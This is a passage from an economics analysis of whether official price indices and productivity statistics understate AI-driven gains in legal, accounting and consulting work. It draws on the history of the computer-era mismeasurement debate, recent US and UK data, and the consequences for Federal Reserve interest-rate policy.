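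If a price index overstates inflation by one point every year, measured productivity growth is always one point too low. Suppose true growth falls from 3 percent to 2. Measured growth falls from 2 percent to 1, and the slowdown is the same size in both. In general:

measured growth = true growth − bias

change in measured growth = change in true growth − change in bias

Mismeasurement can create the appearance of a productivity slowdown only if the bias grows, because a constant bias lowers measured growth by the same amount in both periods. The bias for the whole economy is the bias in the badly measured industries multiplied by their share of output, so it grows if the errors in those industries get worse or if their share rises.

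Griliches relied heavily on the growth of hard-to-measure industries, whose share of output rose by 17.8 points between 1947 and 1990 by his own figures. For that shift alone to account for a slowdown of 1.6 points, the statistics would have to understate growth in those industries by about 9 points a year more than elsewhere. Comparisons of pricing methods have suggested a gap of about one point a year for hourly rates. With a gap of that size, the shift accounts for less than 0.2 points of the slowdown. Sichel (2000), in *The Productivity Slowdown*, tested the argument directly and found that the shift made little difference.

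There is also little sign that the errors within industries suddenly became worse. The official figures for supermarkets left out the convenience of longer opening hours and wider choice, but Baily and Gordon found that both had improved faster before the slowdown than after it. The typical store stocked 2,200 items in 1950, 9,000 in 1972 and about 17,500 in 1985. If anything, the statistics missed more in the earlier period. Triplett adds that productivity growth dropped abruptly after 1973, while any worsening of measurement would have been gradual.

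Baily and Gordon also separated errors that affect the whole economy from those that only shift measured productivity between industries, as happens when businesses buy the mismeasured service as an input. They found that measurement error could explain "some, but not much" of the slowdown. It accounted for at most about 0.5 of the roughly 1.6 percentage points, and most of that came from the changing skills of the workforce, not from prices.

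Griliches eventually came close to this view. In *A Perspective on What We Know About the Sources of Productivity Growth* (2001), he judged that measurement errors were plausible but probably too small to account for the whole slowdown. He also challenged his earlier argument by asking why, if nobody knows how to measure productivity in services, the official figures showed it growing there in the 1950s and 1960s. The same question applies to law, where measured productivity grew 1.14 percent a year before 1972. Either the statistics of the 1960s were wrong too, or something changed that economists have never properly identified.

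For AI, the claim is instead that the statistics are hiding a speed-up, but a constant bias can't hide a speed-up either.

### The Federal Reserve in the 1990s

The question mattered for interest rates. If productivity was growing faster than the figures showed, the American economy could expand quickly without causing inflation. Otherwise, rapid growth and low unemployment were a warning that inflation could rise.

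Anderson and Kliesen (2010), in *FOMC Learning and Productivity Growth (1985-2003)*, followed the debate through the transcripts of the Federal Open Market Committee, which sets American interest rates. The aggregate data initially showed little improvement, while reports from individual companies hinted at an acceleration. Some members feared that the economy was overheating. Alan Greenspan, the chairman, believed that information technology had expanded what the economy could produce. He came to distrust both the data and the forecasts, according to Anderson and Kliesen (2011), in *How does the FOMC learn about economic revolutions?*

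Greenspan's view helped persuade the committee to hold rates steady in 1996 despite calls to raise them, according to the St. Louis Fed's *Guiding Monetary Policy during a Productivity Boom* (2026). Official figures later showed a boom too, with labour productivity growing 2.8 percent a year from 1995 to 2004.

He had been right about the acceleration, but the episode is weak evidence that a boom can stay hidden, because the acceleration appeared in the ordinary statistics within a few years. Some of it came from changes in measurement. Gordon (1999), in *Has the "New Economy" Rendered the Productivity Slowdown Obsolete?*, names better price deflators as one of three causes of the rebound, along with the usual rise in productivity when demand is strong. A forecaster in 1999 who compared the new figures with the old ones without allowing for the measurement changes would have overestimated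 the real improvement.

### The slowdown after 2004

Productivity growth fell again after 2004, as smartphones and free online services spread, and some economists again suspected that the statistics were missing gains. This time two studies tested the idea thoroughly.

In *Does the United States Have a Productivity Slowdown or a Measurement Problem?*, Byrne, Fernald and Reinsdorf (2016) examined why business productivity growth had fallen by more than 1¾ percentage points, from about 3¼ percent a year. They corrected the price indices for computers, communications equipment and software, added investments that the national accounts leave out, and allowed for internet quality, online shopping, globalisation and fracking. These corrections raised growth after 2004 but raised it even more for 1995–2004, making the slowdown slightly bigger.

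The main reason was that the United States had stopped making much of the equipment that statisticians mismeasured. The errors in computer prices had worsened somewhat, but they affected a shrinking share of domestic output.

Byrne and colleagues also tested Griliches's argument about the mix of industries. The poorly measured industries' share of value added rose about 10 points between 1987 and 2013, and their total factor productivity hardly grew, while that of the well-measured industries grew 2 percent a year. By the end of the period, the shift should have lowered overall growth by about 0.2 points a year (10 percent of 2 points). The actual effect was smaller, and the slowdown looked almost the same when they held every industry at its 1987 weight. The slowdown was also just as visible in wholesale and retail trade and in manufacturing, where measurement is relatively good.

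Syverson worked backwards from the amount that the statistics would have had to miss. In Syverson (2016), *Challenges to Mismeasurement Explanations for the U.S. Productivity Slowdown*, he calculates that output in 2015 would have been $2.7 trillion higher if productivity had kept growing at its earlier pace, or $8,400 for every American. He tested whether hidden gains could plausibly be that large in four ways:

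- At least two dozen other rich countries had similar slowdowns, and their size had nothing to do with how much digital technology a country made or used.
- The largest published estimate of what the internet was worth to consumers came to about a third of the missing output, even with generous assumptions about the value of people's time.
- If the digital industries had really produced all the missing output, their labour productivity would have risen 363 percent in 11 years.
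- National income had exceeded national output since 1998, as one might expect if companies were paying staff to make things they gave away. But the gap opened during the boom, and it came from high profits instead of wages.

Syverson doesn't consider any of these decisive alone. Together they make it very hard to argue that mismeasurement caused the slowdown, though it could have contributed a little. They also don't show that the statistics measured the level of growth correctly, which wasn't the aim of either study.

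### Gains that arrive late

The economic historian Paul David answered Solow differently, by comparing the computer with the dynamo, or electric generator. Electrification had no effect on factory productivity until the early 1920s, four decades after the first central power station opened, and by then just over half of factories' mechanical power was electric. Manufacturers with working water or steam power had little reason to replace it. On this view, the statistics of the 1980s were accurate, and the gains from computers hadn't happened yet.

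Triplett doubted the comparison between computers and electricity because their prices changed so differently. Electricity only began to get cheaper in its fourth decade, whereas the price of computing power fell more than two-thousandfold in about 45 years. Electricity therefore spread first to new uses, while cheap computers quickly replaced older ways of doing calculations. As computing kept getting cheaper, people found further uses for it that were worth less and less. AI's price history looks much more like the computer's, and AI has gone straight into existing tasks such as drafting and research. But the need to check AI's output and get clients' consent holds lawyers back more than price does, and cheaper models don't remove that need.

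*Why Is Productivity Growth Slow?* (Syverson, 2018) lists four possible reasons for weak growth in a time of impressive technology: delay, mismeasurement, false hopes, and gains used up in the fight over them. Syverson, Erik Brynjolfsson and Daniel Rock also combined delay with mismeasurement in a theory called the productivity J-curve. To benefit from a major new technology, a company has to redesign its work, train its staff and build up data. This work is a kind of investment, but the national accounts mostly treat it as a current cost. Measured productivity is therefore too low while companies reorganise and grows too fast when the benefits arrive, which gives the curve its shape.

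Suppose a law firm works 100 hours a week. In the second year, it spends ten of those hours rebuilding its contract templates around an AI tool. In the third year, its lawyers do 15 percent more client work per hour. The table shows three measures of the firm's productivity, each set to 100 in the first year.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hours on client work | 100 | 90 | 100 |
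| Hours on reorganisation | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Measured productivity, with a correct price index | 100 | 90 | 115 |
| The same, counting reorganisation as investment | 100 | 100 | 115 |
| Measured productivity, with an hourly-rate index | 100 | 90 | 100 |

With a correct price index, measured productivity falls 10 percent and then jumps 28 percent, while actual productivity is flat and then rises 15 percent. The error disappears once the firm stops reorganising. Total factor productivity would remain distorted for longer, as it does whenever the accounts leave out an asset.

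An hourly-rate index gives a worse result because it counts only the hours the firm charges to clients. The ten hours of reorganisation lower measured productivity as before, but the faster work in the third year never raises it above its old level. For law firms measured this way, the official figures would show the drop in productivity during AI adoption but not the later gain, however long we waited.

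The J-curve is an attractive explanation for weak early figures, which makes it easy to misuse. A technology that will never pay off also shows a dip at first. Economists can test the theory by estimating the missing investment, but the record after 2004 is not encouraging. When Byrne and colleagues added a broader measure of this investment to their other corrections, the slowdown in total factor productivity was still slightly worse than in the published data. That result concerns an earlier technology, though, and companies may be investing much more in reorganising around AI.

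### What carries over to AI

In one respect the case for mismeasurement is stronger now than it was for computers. The bias in an hourly-rate index gets larger when productivity grows faster, whereas the statistics would have missed supermarkets' longer opening hours by about as much whether productivity was growing quickly or slowly. A growing error of this kind would answer the constant-bias argument, but on current evidence it would be small. If AI saved 3 percent of billed time over three years, the bias would be about one percentage point a year higher during those years and then fall back.

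Mismeasurement in professional services can have only a limited effect on the national figures because professional work sold to final users is only about 3.2 percent of American GDP. To hide one point of annual GDP growth, the price indices would have to miss about 31 points of productivity growth in professional services every year, which is as implausible as Syverson's 363 percent.

The surest way to check for mismeasurement is to replace the suspect price index and see whether measured productivity changes, as it did with computers. Until 1986, the American national accounts treated computer prices as unchanged. The new index fell by 15 percent a year or more, and Griliches reports that it alone accounted for about a third of the recovery in manufacturing productivity in the 1980s. He found a similar problem with generic drugs, which entered the market at about half the price of the original.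 Statisticians treated them as separate products, so the index recorded no price fall when patients switched. An index of hourly legal fees would miss a price cut in the same way if it treated a fixed fee as a new product.

Atalay (2025) applied such a check to the whole American economy by comparing consumer price indices with producer and import price indices. The comparison suggests that official figures understate total factor productivity growth by 1.7 percentage points a year in durable manufacturing and 0.4 in nondurable manufacturing, but do not understate it elsewhere. The lack of understatement elsewhere is less reassuring for law and consulting than it sounds, because the method detects an error only if the consumer index is more accurate than the producer index. For an hour of a lawyer's time, both could be wrong by the same amount. Households also buy little management consulting,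 so there is hardly any consumer price to compare.

A better index also has to cover the years before AI. The rough British calculation that replaced time-based pricing with model pricing raised estimated productivity growth in professional services by 0.9 percentage points a year between 2006 and 2016, before chatbots could have contributed. If the same substitution added 0.9 points a year since 2023, the statistics would be understating growth by no more than they did before. Only a larger correction would point to a hidden gain from AI.

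## What the figures of 2025 and 2026 show

US output per hour in the nonfarm business sector has grown by an average of 2.3 percent a year since the end of 2019, compared with 1.5 percent between 2007 and 2019. In the third quarter of 2026, it was 2.4 percent higher than a year earlier, according to BLS's *Productivity and Costs* (2026). AI may therefore already be raising measured productivity, and any hidden gain in professional services would come on top of that. In Britain, economists disagree about how much productivity has picked up, because they count workers differently.

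### American output per hour

The quarterly figures vary too much to show a small effect. Output per hour grew at an annual rate of 4.9 percent in the third quarter of 2026, the fastest since 2020, after only 0.3 percent in the first. BLS also revises its estimates substantially. Capital Economics, a consultancy, cited growth of 4.9 percent for the third quarter of 2025, which BLS raised to 5.2 percent in March 2026. Quartz (2026) reported that a downward revision for early 2026 surprised forecasters.

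| Quarter | Earlier estimate | Later estimate | Main reason for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q3 2025 | 4.9% | 5.2% | BLS lowered its count of hours |
| Q1 2026 | 0.8% | 0.3% | Lower output |
| Q3 2026 | 3.6% | 4.9% | Higher output |

The last of these revisions also raised productivity growth over the whole year to 2.4 percent, from the 2.1 percent reported about a month earlier in BLS's *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent from third quarter 2025*. The middle estimate for hidden gains in professional work was 0.12 points of GDP growth a year, less than half the size of that 0.3-point revision, so nobody could confirm or rule out such a gain from the headline figures.

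Output per hour also rises when companies buy more equipment or when strong demand keeps staff and machines busier. The Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco's *Total Factor Productivity* (2026) is designed to remove both effects. It shows total factor productivity up 1.1 percent over the year to the second quarter of 2026, but down 0.42 percent after adjusting for how intensively firms used their workers and equipment. The adjusted figure grew at an annual rate of 2.35 percent in the third quarter of 2025 but was shrinking at about 2.2 percent by the second quarter of 2026. The adjustment is an estimate, and the series stops before the strong third quarter of 2026, but it shows no sign of a technology-driven boom.

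Over a longer period, the result is a little better. *Productivity-Driven Growth Confronts Elevated Inflation* (Li, 2026) finds that output per hour grew 2.5 percent a year from early 2023 to the second quarter of 2026, up from 1.5 percent between 2005 and 2022. Total factor productivity, adjusted in the same way, grew 0.7 percent a year, up from 0.5. Total factor productivity therefore accounts for only about 0.2 points of the one-point acceleration, and investment and busier use of resources account for most of the rest. Total factor productivity grew 2 percent a year in the boom of 1996 to 2004.

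AI accounts for some of that investment, since companies are building data centres and filling them with servers. The San Francisco Fed's *Have We Entered an Era of High Productivity Growth?* attributes the improvement so far to better tools for workers, with no broader gain yet. But higher measured productivity at a cloud company that has bought servers is poor evidence that lawyers are getting through more contracts.

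These figures are consistent with the November 2026 assessment by Carollo and colleagues at the Federal Reserve that AI's effect has been small so far and that the pickup probably predates generative AI. The faster growth since 2019 includes three years before ChatGPT existed. They did most of their analysis in June, so it doesn't cover the third-quarter jump. They still expect AI to have large and persistent effects on productivity eventually, and think growth may rise further over the next several years.

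### Information against professional services

An economy-wide average could hide a large gain in a few industries. The St. Louis Fed's *Early signs of AI-driven productivity growth in the information sector?* (2026) reports that output per worker in the information sector rose 13.7 percent between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026, compared with 2.2 percent for the whole economy. The sector includes publishing, broadcasting, telecommunications and data centres. Its output per worker had been growing 7.7 percent a year since 2010, so growth sped up by about six percentage points.

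Li compared each industry's contribution to labour productivity growth in 2024–25 with its contribution in 2006–19. The contribution of professional services rose the most. Census Bureau surveys find that businesses also use AI heavily in information, finance and education, but those three industries contributed no more than before.

The two results are compatible. Li's comparison ends in 2025, while half of the St. Louis period falls in 2026. An industry's contribution also depends on its size, and the information sector employs 1.8 percent of American workers. Much of the sector's growth may come from data centres, which have few staff and a lot of expensive equipment, so adding servers sharply raises output per worker.

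Li's finding that professional services improved the most is compatible with hidden gains in parts of the industry, because the category is broad. *The AI Buildout and the Economy*, a Federal Reserve note (Soto, Thieu and Allen, 2026), cites research showing that programming-intensive occupations cluster in professional and technical services more than in the information sector. Software developers could therefore have produced the whole improvement while measured productivity at law firms stood still.

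Soto and colleagues also sorted industries by their exposure to AI. Productivity has grown faster in the high-exposure group, which consists of information, finance, and professional and business services, than in the others. But the group's lead has stayed about the same over time, and they would expect AI to widen it.

Mismeasured prices would weaken that test. A hidden gain in legal work makes productivity growth look too low at law firms, which are in the high-exposure group, and too high at the manufacturers and retailers that hire them, which are in the medium-exposure group. This error narrows the gap between the groups that the test is meant to detect. Soto and colleagues warn that falling service prices can distort measured output and that AI's contribution may show up in the industries that buy the service. If the hidden gain were a few percent, the distortion would be small.

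In its latest release, BLS reports that output per hour at nonfinancial corporations rose 5.0 percent over the year to the third quarter, twice the rate for nonfarm business as a whole. The rest of the business sector must have done much worse. It consists of financial companies, sole proprietors and partnerships, including many law and accounting firms. Federal Reserve economists noticed the same split in the 1990s and concluded that the price indices for unincorporated businesses probably overstated inflation. One year of data is much weaker evidence than their three decades, and the two series rely on different source data, so a later revision could close the gap.

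### Official prices for professional work

BLS's annual tables for selected service industries leave out law, accounting and consulting. The best available check on those three is therefore the price indices that statisticians would use to calculate real output. If AI were making the work cheaper and the indices reflected that, some of them should be falling.

Prices for legal services are rising quickly. The table shows the April values of two BLS legal price indices, as published by FRED. Both started at 100 in December 2014.

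| April | Business and commercial legal work | Change over the year | Other legal services | Change over the year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 145.0 | | 111.2 | |
| 2023 | 155.4 | +7.1% | 121.1 | +8.9% |
| 2024 | 174.1 | +12.0% | 122.9 | +1.5% |
| 2025 | 191.5 | +10.0% | 124.3 | +1.2% |
| 2026 | 208.9 | +9.1% | 126.2 | +1.6% |

Business legal prices rose 44 percent in four years, so law firms needed 44 percent more receipts from business clients just to keep their measured real output from falling. In British telecommunications, by contrast, the official price has fallen 21 percent since 2019, partly because the ONS adopted a method in 2022 that gives more weight to the falling price of data (Aubrey 2026, *Is AI observable in the UK productivity statistics?*). If receipts had not changed, that fall alone would have raised measured real output by 27 percent (1 / 0.79). Part of the contrast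 between the information sector and the professions therefore comes from the price indices, regardless of any effect from AI.

The legal figures also allow a rough estimate of how much of the extra revenue at big American law firms would count as output. Revenue at the 100 largest rose 13 percent in 2025, and billable hours rose 0.1 percent at the 50 for which data exist. The price index for business legal work averaged 10.2 percent higher in 2025 than in 2024. Adjusted for that increase, output rose about 2.5 percent (1.13 / 1.102), and output per billed hour about 2.4 percent. Adjusting instead for the 9 percent rise in these firms' own hourly rates puts growth in output per billed hour at 3.6 percent. The index covers all firms and the revenue only the biggest, so neither estimate is reliable. Either rate would be respectable for almost any industry, but the choice of price measure changes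 the result by more than a percentage point, which is as much as AI might plausibly have added.

Growth in business legal prices slowed from 12 percent to 9 percent between 2024 and 2026, while AI tools improved and general inflation picked up again. If the index followed hourly rates and AI were speeding up legal work, the hidden productivity gain would have appeared as faster price growth. Growth in hourly rates could have slowed for other reasons and masked a growing bias in the index, but the timing doesn't suggest that the bias grew.

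The weakness of the other legal index is that it rarely changes. It moved in only 10 of the 53 months after January 2022, seven of them a January or February, and it stayed at the same level throughout 2023. Firms either review these prices once a year or copy their previous answer into the form. The index fell 1.1 percent in June 2026, its first decline since January 2022, but the drop is too small to attribute to any cause.

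The remaining indices are less uniform. This table gives the most recent movements that FRED and BLS's *Producer Price Index* report for each.

| Price index | Period | Start | End | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offices of lawyers | October 2025 to October 2026 | 318.8 | 339.0 | +6.3% |
| Accounting services | January to May 2026 | 139.7 | 137.6 | −1.5% |
| Financial auditing | January to May 2026 | 189.3 | 188.8 | −0.3% |
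| Tax preparation and planning | May to September 2026 | 141.3 | 141.3 | 0% |
| General management consulting | June to October 2026 | 154.4 | 146.1 | −5.4% |
| Management and technical consulting | July to September 2026 | 132.2 | 119.9 | −9.3% |
| Logistics consulting | July to August 2026 | 136.3 | 106.1 | −22.1% |

Lawyers raise their prices mostly at the turn of the year, so their price index has hardly moved since the spring. Accounting prices have slipped, but the decline may be seasonal, because the period includes the annual tax rush and the Bureau of Labor Statistics doesn't seasonally adjust that series. The seasonally adjusted index for tax preparation is flat.

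The consulting index is the American index most likely to capture an AI gain, because BLS lets consulting firms update the hours in their model jobs. In the earlier example, a consultancy that halved its analysts' hours reported a 28 percent fall in price, so a few firms revising their model jobs could easily produce the drop in logistics consulting.

There are reasons to doubt that AI caused the August drop. AI savings should arrive gradually and across many kinds of consulting, but the logistics index rose 4.4 percent in July and then fell by more than a fifth in August. The overall consulting index then stayed at 119.861 in September. A sudden drop followed by no change looks more like one or two large respondents changing their answers or leaving the sample than like a technology spreading. Deeper discounts would have the same effect by lowering the realisation rate. BLS does not give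 a cause for the changes, and it can still revise the figures, as it did with the December 2025 index for business legal work.

General management consulting is a better candidate. Its prices fell in July and August and had not recovered by October. If receipts stayed the same, a 5.4 percent fall in prices would mean 5.7 percent more real output, a large gain for four months. But the fall could equally reflect weak demand for consultants, in which case receipts would have fallen too.

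Other consulting indices show that the monthly figures may contain little information. The marketing consulting index was 67.371 in every month from May to September 2025, according to FRED, a third below its 2006 level. The price of marketing consulting, at least as BLS measures it, was falling long before generative AI.

### The case for an effect already in the data

Some economists think AI is already raising measured productivity. The closest look at industry data comes from the agency that compiles GDP, in *Early Estimates of the Impact of AI Within BEA's Industry Economic Accounts* (Highfill and Samuels, 2026). The accounts have no line for AI, so Highfill and Samuels estimated its effect indirectly. In their main model, AI raises productivity, reduces the inputs an industry needs, and is associated with a shift towards younger and less educated workers. The result was less robust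 when they specified the model differently. Their estimate could also be too low, because they started from the official industry accounts, which omit any gain that the deflators had removed.

Capital Economics argued from aggregate figures for the strong third quarter of 2025 that AI was bringing lasting benefits well beyond the value of data-centre investment, because American productivity was growing much faster than in other rich countries and about twice as fast as in the decade before the pandemic. But productivity grew only 1.9 percent over that year, and a comparison between countries can't separate the effect of AI from that of American consumer demand, cheap energy or anything else that sets the United States apart.

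The St. Louis Fed's *AI and Productivity* (2026) finds that firms increasingly mention AI when they discuss productivity improvements on earnings calls, although its effects aren't clear in aggregate data. Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *Fortune* that Goldman Sachs found no meaningful relationship between AI and productivity across the economy, but did find gains of about 30 percent in two specific uses.

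Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) surveyed executives at typical American firms for *AI, Productivity, and Work* and found that AI use was widespread but shallow. The executives reported gains and expected larger ones, especially in finance and high-skill services. The gains seemed to come more from new products and higher demand than from cost cuts, which would help explain why hours haven't fallen.

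Managers perceived larger gains than the researchers could measure. Fortune (2026) reported that the Federal Reserve attributed a gap of this kind to output that had yet to arrive. Managers may also be too optimistic. In professional firms, the gap could also arise because the researchers measured gains with indicators such as revenue. A law firm that works faster and passes the saving on to its clients has lower revenue per lawyer, so a gain that managers rightly perceive would show up as a loss. This error would not depend on any official price index.

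San Francisco Fed economists quoted by Fortune thought that, if the mid-1990s are a guide, an AI boom might become clear only in retrospect. The 1990s boom showed up in the ordinary statistics within a few years. If AI follows the same course, the boom should appear in the figures for 2027 and 2028.

### How many people work in Britain

Britain's productivity recovery depends on which count of workers is used to calculate it. *UK national productivity trends*, by Barbas, Valero and Van Reenen (2026) of the London School of Economics (LSE), compares the Labour Force Survey, which asks households about work, with Real Time Information (RTI), the payroll records that employers must file with the tax authority. Between the third quarter of 2024 and the first quarter of 2026, the number of employees rose by 377,000 in the survey but fell by 133,000 in the tax records.

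Output per worker therefore rose 2.4 percent over those six quarters using the tax records, and 0.3 percent using the survey. The first figure is the source of the widely quoted growth rate of 1.6 percent a year, up from about 0.3 percent a year over the previous decade on the same basis. Using the survey, growth slowed from about 0.5 percent a year to 0.25 percent. An August update by Barbas and colleagues extended the comparison to the second quarter of 2026 and found a gain of 2.8 percent using the tax records, still 1.6 percent a year, and 0.3 percent using the survey.

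The tax records are almost certainly the better count of employees. The ONS has improved its survey since January 2024, partly by enlarging the sample, and the survey now picks up working people it used to miss. Some of the employment growth it records is therefore a result of these improvements. The ONS now advises users to focus on the estimates based on tax records.

Tax records don't include hours, however. Du explains in *The boom in the denominator* that the ONS multiplies the better count of workers by average hours from the same troubled survey, and that the government has dropped a plan to make employers report hours. She also shows that the choice between counting workers and counting hours matters nearly as much as the choice of data source.

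| Growth over the year to Q2 2026 | Labour Force Survey | Tax records |
|---|---|---|
| Output per worker | +0.4% | +1.4% |
| Output per hour | −0.2% | +0.7% |

Comparing the 1.6 percent with a survey figure for output per hour, as some press coverage does, therefore combines two separate differences. The hourly figure is also volatile. On the tax-based measure, its annual growth was 2.1 percent in the first quarter and 0.7 percent in the second, according to the ONS. Resolution Foundation (2026), a think tank, averages over two years to smooth this out. It finds that output per hour has grown 1.1 percent a year since the third quarter of 2024, after falling an average of 0.7 percent a year in the two years before.

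Economists also disagree about the cause. John Van Reenen, one of the LSE economists, has suggested that the recovery might include the first effects of the AI boom on the whole economy. The Resolution Foundation finds it spread broadly across the same workers, jobs and sectors, which doesn't fit well with a technology concentrated in office work. Du thinks weak firms may be closing and their staff moving to stronger ones, which can raise productivity without any firm improving. In 2024, 14 percent of British firms closed, while new ones amounted to 12.6 percent. Even the sector figures can't distinguish such moves from improvement within firms, because a worker who moves from a failing restaurant to a good one stays in hospitality.

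Aubrey looked for signs of AI in the sector figures and found them mainly in data centres. Professional and scientific services, finance and information together added two percentage points to productivity between 2019 and 2025. He also sees possible signs of AI in professional services, whose share of labour fell during 2025, but he can't separate them from the effects of a weak business climate. All the sector figures still use the Labour Force Survey.

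The optimistic and pessimistic estimates of British productivity differ only in the number of workers they use. They all use the same output series, so if the price indices for services overstate inflation, they are all too low by the same amount.

### Four explanations compared

In workplace studies, AI saves a few percent of working hours. Four explanations could account for the lack of a clear gain in the official figures for professional services. The gains may be small. They may be large at a few firms and slow to spread. They may be offset by subscriptions, time spent checking AI output, or extra documents that somebody else has to read. Or they may be real but mismeasured. The table lists each explanation's predictions and how well they fit the evidence, most of which comes from American law firms.

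| | Small gains | Slow spread | Offsets elsewhere | Mismeasurement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Receipts | Follow demand and rates. Fits | Grow fastest at early adopters. Unclear | Follow demand and rates. Fits | Grow faster than hours. Fits |
| Hours | Fall slightly or not at all. Fits | Fall at a few firms. Unclear | Unchanged, with checking in place of drafting. Fits | Unchanged if firms do more jobs, lower if not. Unclear |
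| Fees | Rise with hourly rates. Fits | Fall first where clients can compare prices. Unclear | Hold up, because the job takes as much effort. Fits | Hourly-rate indices speed up as AI improves. Doesn't fit |
| Margins | Little changed. Unclear | Widen at early adopters. Unclear | Shrink under AI and checking costs. Fits accounting | Widen if firms keep the saving. Unclear |
| Client industries | No effect. Fits | No effect yet. Fits | More documents to read and answer. Unclear | Measured growth slightly too high. Too small to see |

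The hypothesis that gains are small fits the data most often, partly because it predicts very little. Law firms' receipts grew much faster than hours, which could mean that lawyers finished more work per hour and a price index counted the gain as inflation. It could also mean that firms simply raised their rates in a year of strong demand, and they did raise them by 7 to 9 percent.

Profit margins might separate the explanations, since a firm that saves hours without cutting its fees must earn more profit, but the evidence is thin. CPA Trendlines' *Profit Squeeze* reports that billing rates at American accounting firms have recovered but staff costs are rising faster, while employment in the industry has reached a record. This suggests that firms are not keeping large savings as profit. However, higher pay could be absorbing the gain, and a shortage of accountants would squeeze margins with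 or without AI. Across all nonfinancial corporations, profit per unit of output rose 18.7 percent over the year to the third quarter of 2026, but that figure excludes law partnerships and includes the companies that supply the AI boom.

Productivity in manufacturing, a client industry, fell 0.1 percent over the same year, but this is not evidence for or against hidden gains. Under the middle estimate, those gains would add only about 0.2 points to growth in client industries, far less than the ordinary noise in manufacturing data.

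Mismeasurement probably accounts for some of the shortfall, because the price indices for legal work have the weakness the theory depends on. But legal price growth has slowed since 2024, so AI has probably not enlarged the error much so far. Small gains and slow adoption are better explanations for the figures to date, and the gains are small partly because of offsets such as checking AI output.

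The official data can't separate small gains from slow spread, because both can produce the same industry average. If ten percent of firms have become 30 percent more productive and the others haven't changed, the average gain is 3 percent, as it would be if every firm had gained 3 percent. Only the first case has a large gain still to come as other firms catch up. The J-curve makes the data harder to interpret, because a firm that spends this year reorganising around AI looks the same in the accounts as a firm that has gained nothing.

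The data also cannot distinguish a lawyer who finishes more matters at a higher hourly rate from one who raises the rate without finishing more matters, because both bring in the same fees for the same hours. Nor do the data show whether the fall in consulting prices in the summer of 2026 was the first AI gain recorded by a price index or the result of discounts at a few firms.

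## What a hidden gain would do to forecasts and policy

Central banks, budget offices and legislatures act on official figures long before economists agree on what those figures mean. A price index that misses a productivity gain makes inflation look higher and real growth look lower, but it doesn't change the amount of money spent. The harm from the error therefore depends on which of these figures a decision uses.

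### Inflation and interest rates

The Federal Reserve aims for 2 percent inflation in the price index for personal consumption expenditures (PCE), which covers what households buy. If AI makes divorces and tax returns cheaper and the index misses the price drop, measured inflation will be too high, and the Fed may keep interest rates higher than it needs to. Cheaper legal work for companies doesn't cause this error, because any saving they pass on appears in the prices of their own goods.

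A hidden gain would cause only a small error in measured consumer inflation, because professional services make up little of household spending. In mid-2025 households were paying law firms about $131 billion a year, at most 0.7 percent of household consumption. If the price index for this work overstates price growth by 3.7 percentage points a year, the middle estimate of the hidden gain, measured consumer inflation would be 0.03 points too high. The error would be 0.05 points if including tax preparation and similar services doubles the share.

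PCE inflation was 3.7 percent in August 2026, far too high for such an error to explain. Price rises were also widespread. Warsh (2026) noted in *In Our Time*, a speech he gave as Fed chairman, that 54 percent of the index's 199 components had risen by more than 3 percent over the year, compared with 32 percent in the two decades before the pandemic.

The Taylor rule, a common guide to interest rates, raises the rate by 1.5 points for each extra point of inflation. Overstating inflation by 0.05 points would therefore raise the rate by less than 0.1 points, and the Fed usually moves in steps of 0.25. The rule also responds to the output gap, which is the difference between actual and potential output. Potential output is what the economy can produce without pushing up inflation. A deflator error mostly cancels out of the gap, because economists estimate potential output from past output, and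 the error lowers both.

A changing bias in a price index is more dangerous than a steady one. *What Should the Fed Measure?*, a Money and Banking post by the economists Stephen Cecchetti and Kermit Schoenholtz, warns that a change in an index's bias can be mistaken for a change in trend inflation. The post is about shoppers who switch to cheaper goods, but the warning also applies to an hourly-rate index, whose bias grows with productivity.

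### Warsh's bet

Before he became chairman in May 2026, Kevin Warsh argued that AI gave the Fed room to cut rates. *Trump's Fed chair pick argues there's one key reason to lower rates* (2026) reports that he said in a December 2025 interview that the technology could prove "structurally disinflationary", as the internet had. Alan Greenspan reasoned similarly in the 1990s. SemiAnalysis quotes Warsh as saying that policymakers who rely on the data will notice the effect too late and are "going to have to make a bet".

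SemiAnalysis cites the remark to support its dark output argument, but Warsh was talking about data that arrive late, not data that never record the gain. Late data eventually catch up, as they did in the 1990s, so a central bank that bets on a boom learns within a few years whether it was right. An hourly-rate index never catches up, so a central banker who cut rates because of gains hidden in legal work could not use the legal industry's productivity figures to check whether those gains existed.

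*Kevin Warsh just challenged the Fed’s artificial speed limit on US growth*, a Washington Examiner opinion piece supporting Warsh, argues that if the Fed underestimates how much the economy can produce, it will hold back the investment and hiring that would expand that capacity.

The most useful reply, Williams's (2026) speech *Productivity Growth and the Challenge of Real-Time Policymaking*, accepts that the data are late. Williams, the president of the New York Fed, points out that annual productivity growth has swung between −2 and 7 percent around an average of just over 2, so forecasters have needed years to recognise each lasting change since the 1970s. But he concludes that faster trend growth raises real interest rates in the long run and holds inflation down mainly until households and businesses notice it. In his model, inflation falls by less than 0.1 percentage points if they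 recognise the change at once. If Williams is right, a Fed chairman who convinced the public that a boom had begun would shorten the period of low inflation he was counting on.

Another objection is that AI has so far added more to demand than to supply. Money and Banking's *Productivity and Employment* estimates that investment in computing equipment, software and research contributed about one percentage point to US growth in the year to early 2026, just short of the 1999 peak. Builders of data centres compete for workers, chips and electricity before the centres produce anything. According to minutes excerpted in TrendMacro's *FOMC Minutes* (2026), most of the Fed's policymakers thought in June that growth above potential, partly from AI investment, could make inflation more persistent, though some expected AI to lower costs eventually.

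Conversely, if policymakers believed in hidden gains that don't exist, they would keep interest rates too low and inflation would be too high. Money and Banking cites research by the economist Athanasios Orphanides, who attributed the high inflation of the 1970s mainly to this kind of mistake. Policymakers missed a productivity slowdown, so they thought the economy had spare capacity and kept policy loose.

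Estimates of the output gap, which measures spare capacity, are still poor. Across 111 quarters since 1993, Money and Banking finds that today's estimate differs from the original by 1.2 points on average, and that the original had the wrong sign in 21 quarters. Five years of hidden gains at the middle estimate would leave measured GDP about 0.6 percent too low, which is half the average revision.

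Other critics doubt the boom. Levin (2026), in *Is America's New Productivity Boom AI's Doing?*, urged the Fed to treat the strong figures with caution and not as a reason to keep cutting rates. UBS's *Daily update* mocked Warsh's faith in a "productivity pixie".

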